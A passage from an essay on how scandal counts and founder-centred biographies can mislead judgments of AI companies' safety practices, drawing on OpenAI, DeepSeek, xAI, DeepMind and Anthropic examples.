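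Ranking companies by their scandals can also mislead, because lapses are more likely to become public at some companies than at others. Suppose one company skips 10 safety reviews in a year, and each lapse has a 40 per cent chance of becoming public because former employees talk and a lawsuit opens the files. Another skips 30, but each lapse has only a 5 per cent chance of becoming public. On average, the public would hear about four lapses at the first company and one or two at the second, even though the second skipped three times as many reviews.

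The public can read parts of Brockman's diary only because Musk sued OpenAI. The public doesn't know whether any executive at DeepSeek or xAI keeps a diary. Anthropic published its IPO prospectus in October 2026. Listed companies have to disclose more than private ones, so bad news about Anthropic may become more common even if its conduct doesn't change.

People who think their company behaves well have less reason to leak documents or resign in protest, so OpenAI's run of scandals is some evidence of bad practice. But readers can't conclude from it that OpenAI behaves worse than a company whose employees say nothing, unless they also have some idea why those employees are silent.

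Founder-centred accounts also give one person credit or blame for what a group did. Fortune wrote in 2025 that "Liang has seemingly accomplished what these giants could not." Liang himself told Yu that one of DeepSeek's main technical advances began as a young researcher's idea, which a team then spent months getting to work. His account is more believable because he was giving credit to others, although a story about young researchers with freedom also helps him hire more of them.

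The same thing happens with safety decisions. Altman appears in every account of the GPT-4 Turbo episode, but the members of the DSB, who approved the model, are not named in any of them.

### Whether founders deserve the attention

Biographers can reply that founders in this industry have unusual power. Musk told Isaacson that he would run xAI himself. Liang has kept DeepSeek's prices below what he thinks customers would pay, and the company at one point considered dropping its consumer products. Few hired executives could impose such choices on their investors. Even in the corrected Starlink story, Musk, a private businessman, turned down a request from an army at war.

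But several of the same founders lost important fights over control of their companies. Musk couldn't get control of OpenAI or merge it with Tesla, and Hassabis and Suleyman couldn't win DeepMind's independence from Google. Altman got his job back only after a staff revolt. Musk and Liang have had the most freedom in companies they largely funded, which suggests that a founder's freedom depends more on ownership than on having been there at the start.

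The defence is therefore convincing for some decisions. Founders and owners largely determine whether a company exists, what it is trying to build and who can overrule them, so a good biography is a sensible source on those decisions. The defence is much less convincing for the review of a particular model. Murati, who says she made sure GPT-4 Turbo was reviewed, wasn't a founder of OpenAI. Neither was Bob McGrew, who reportedly delivered the refusals to the Superalignment team. An author studying how OpenAI makes safety decisions would learn more from a week with people like them than from another thirty hours with Altman.
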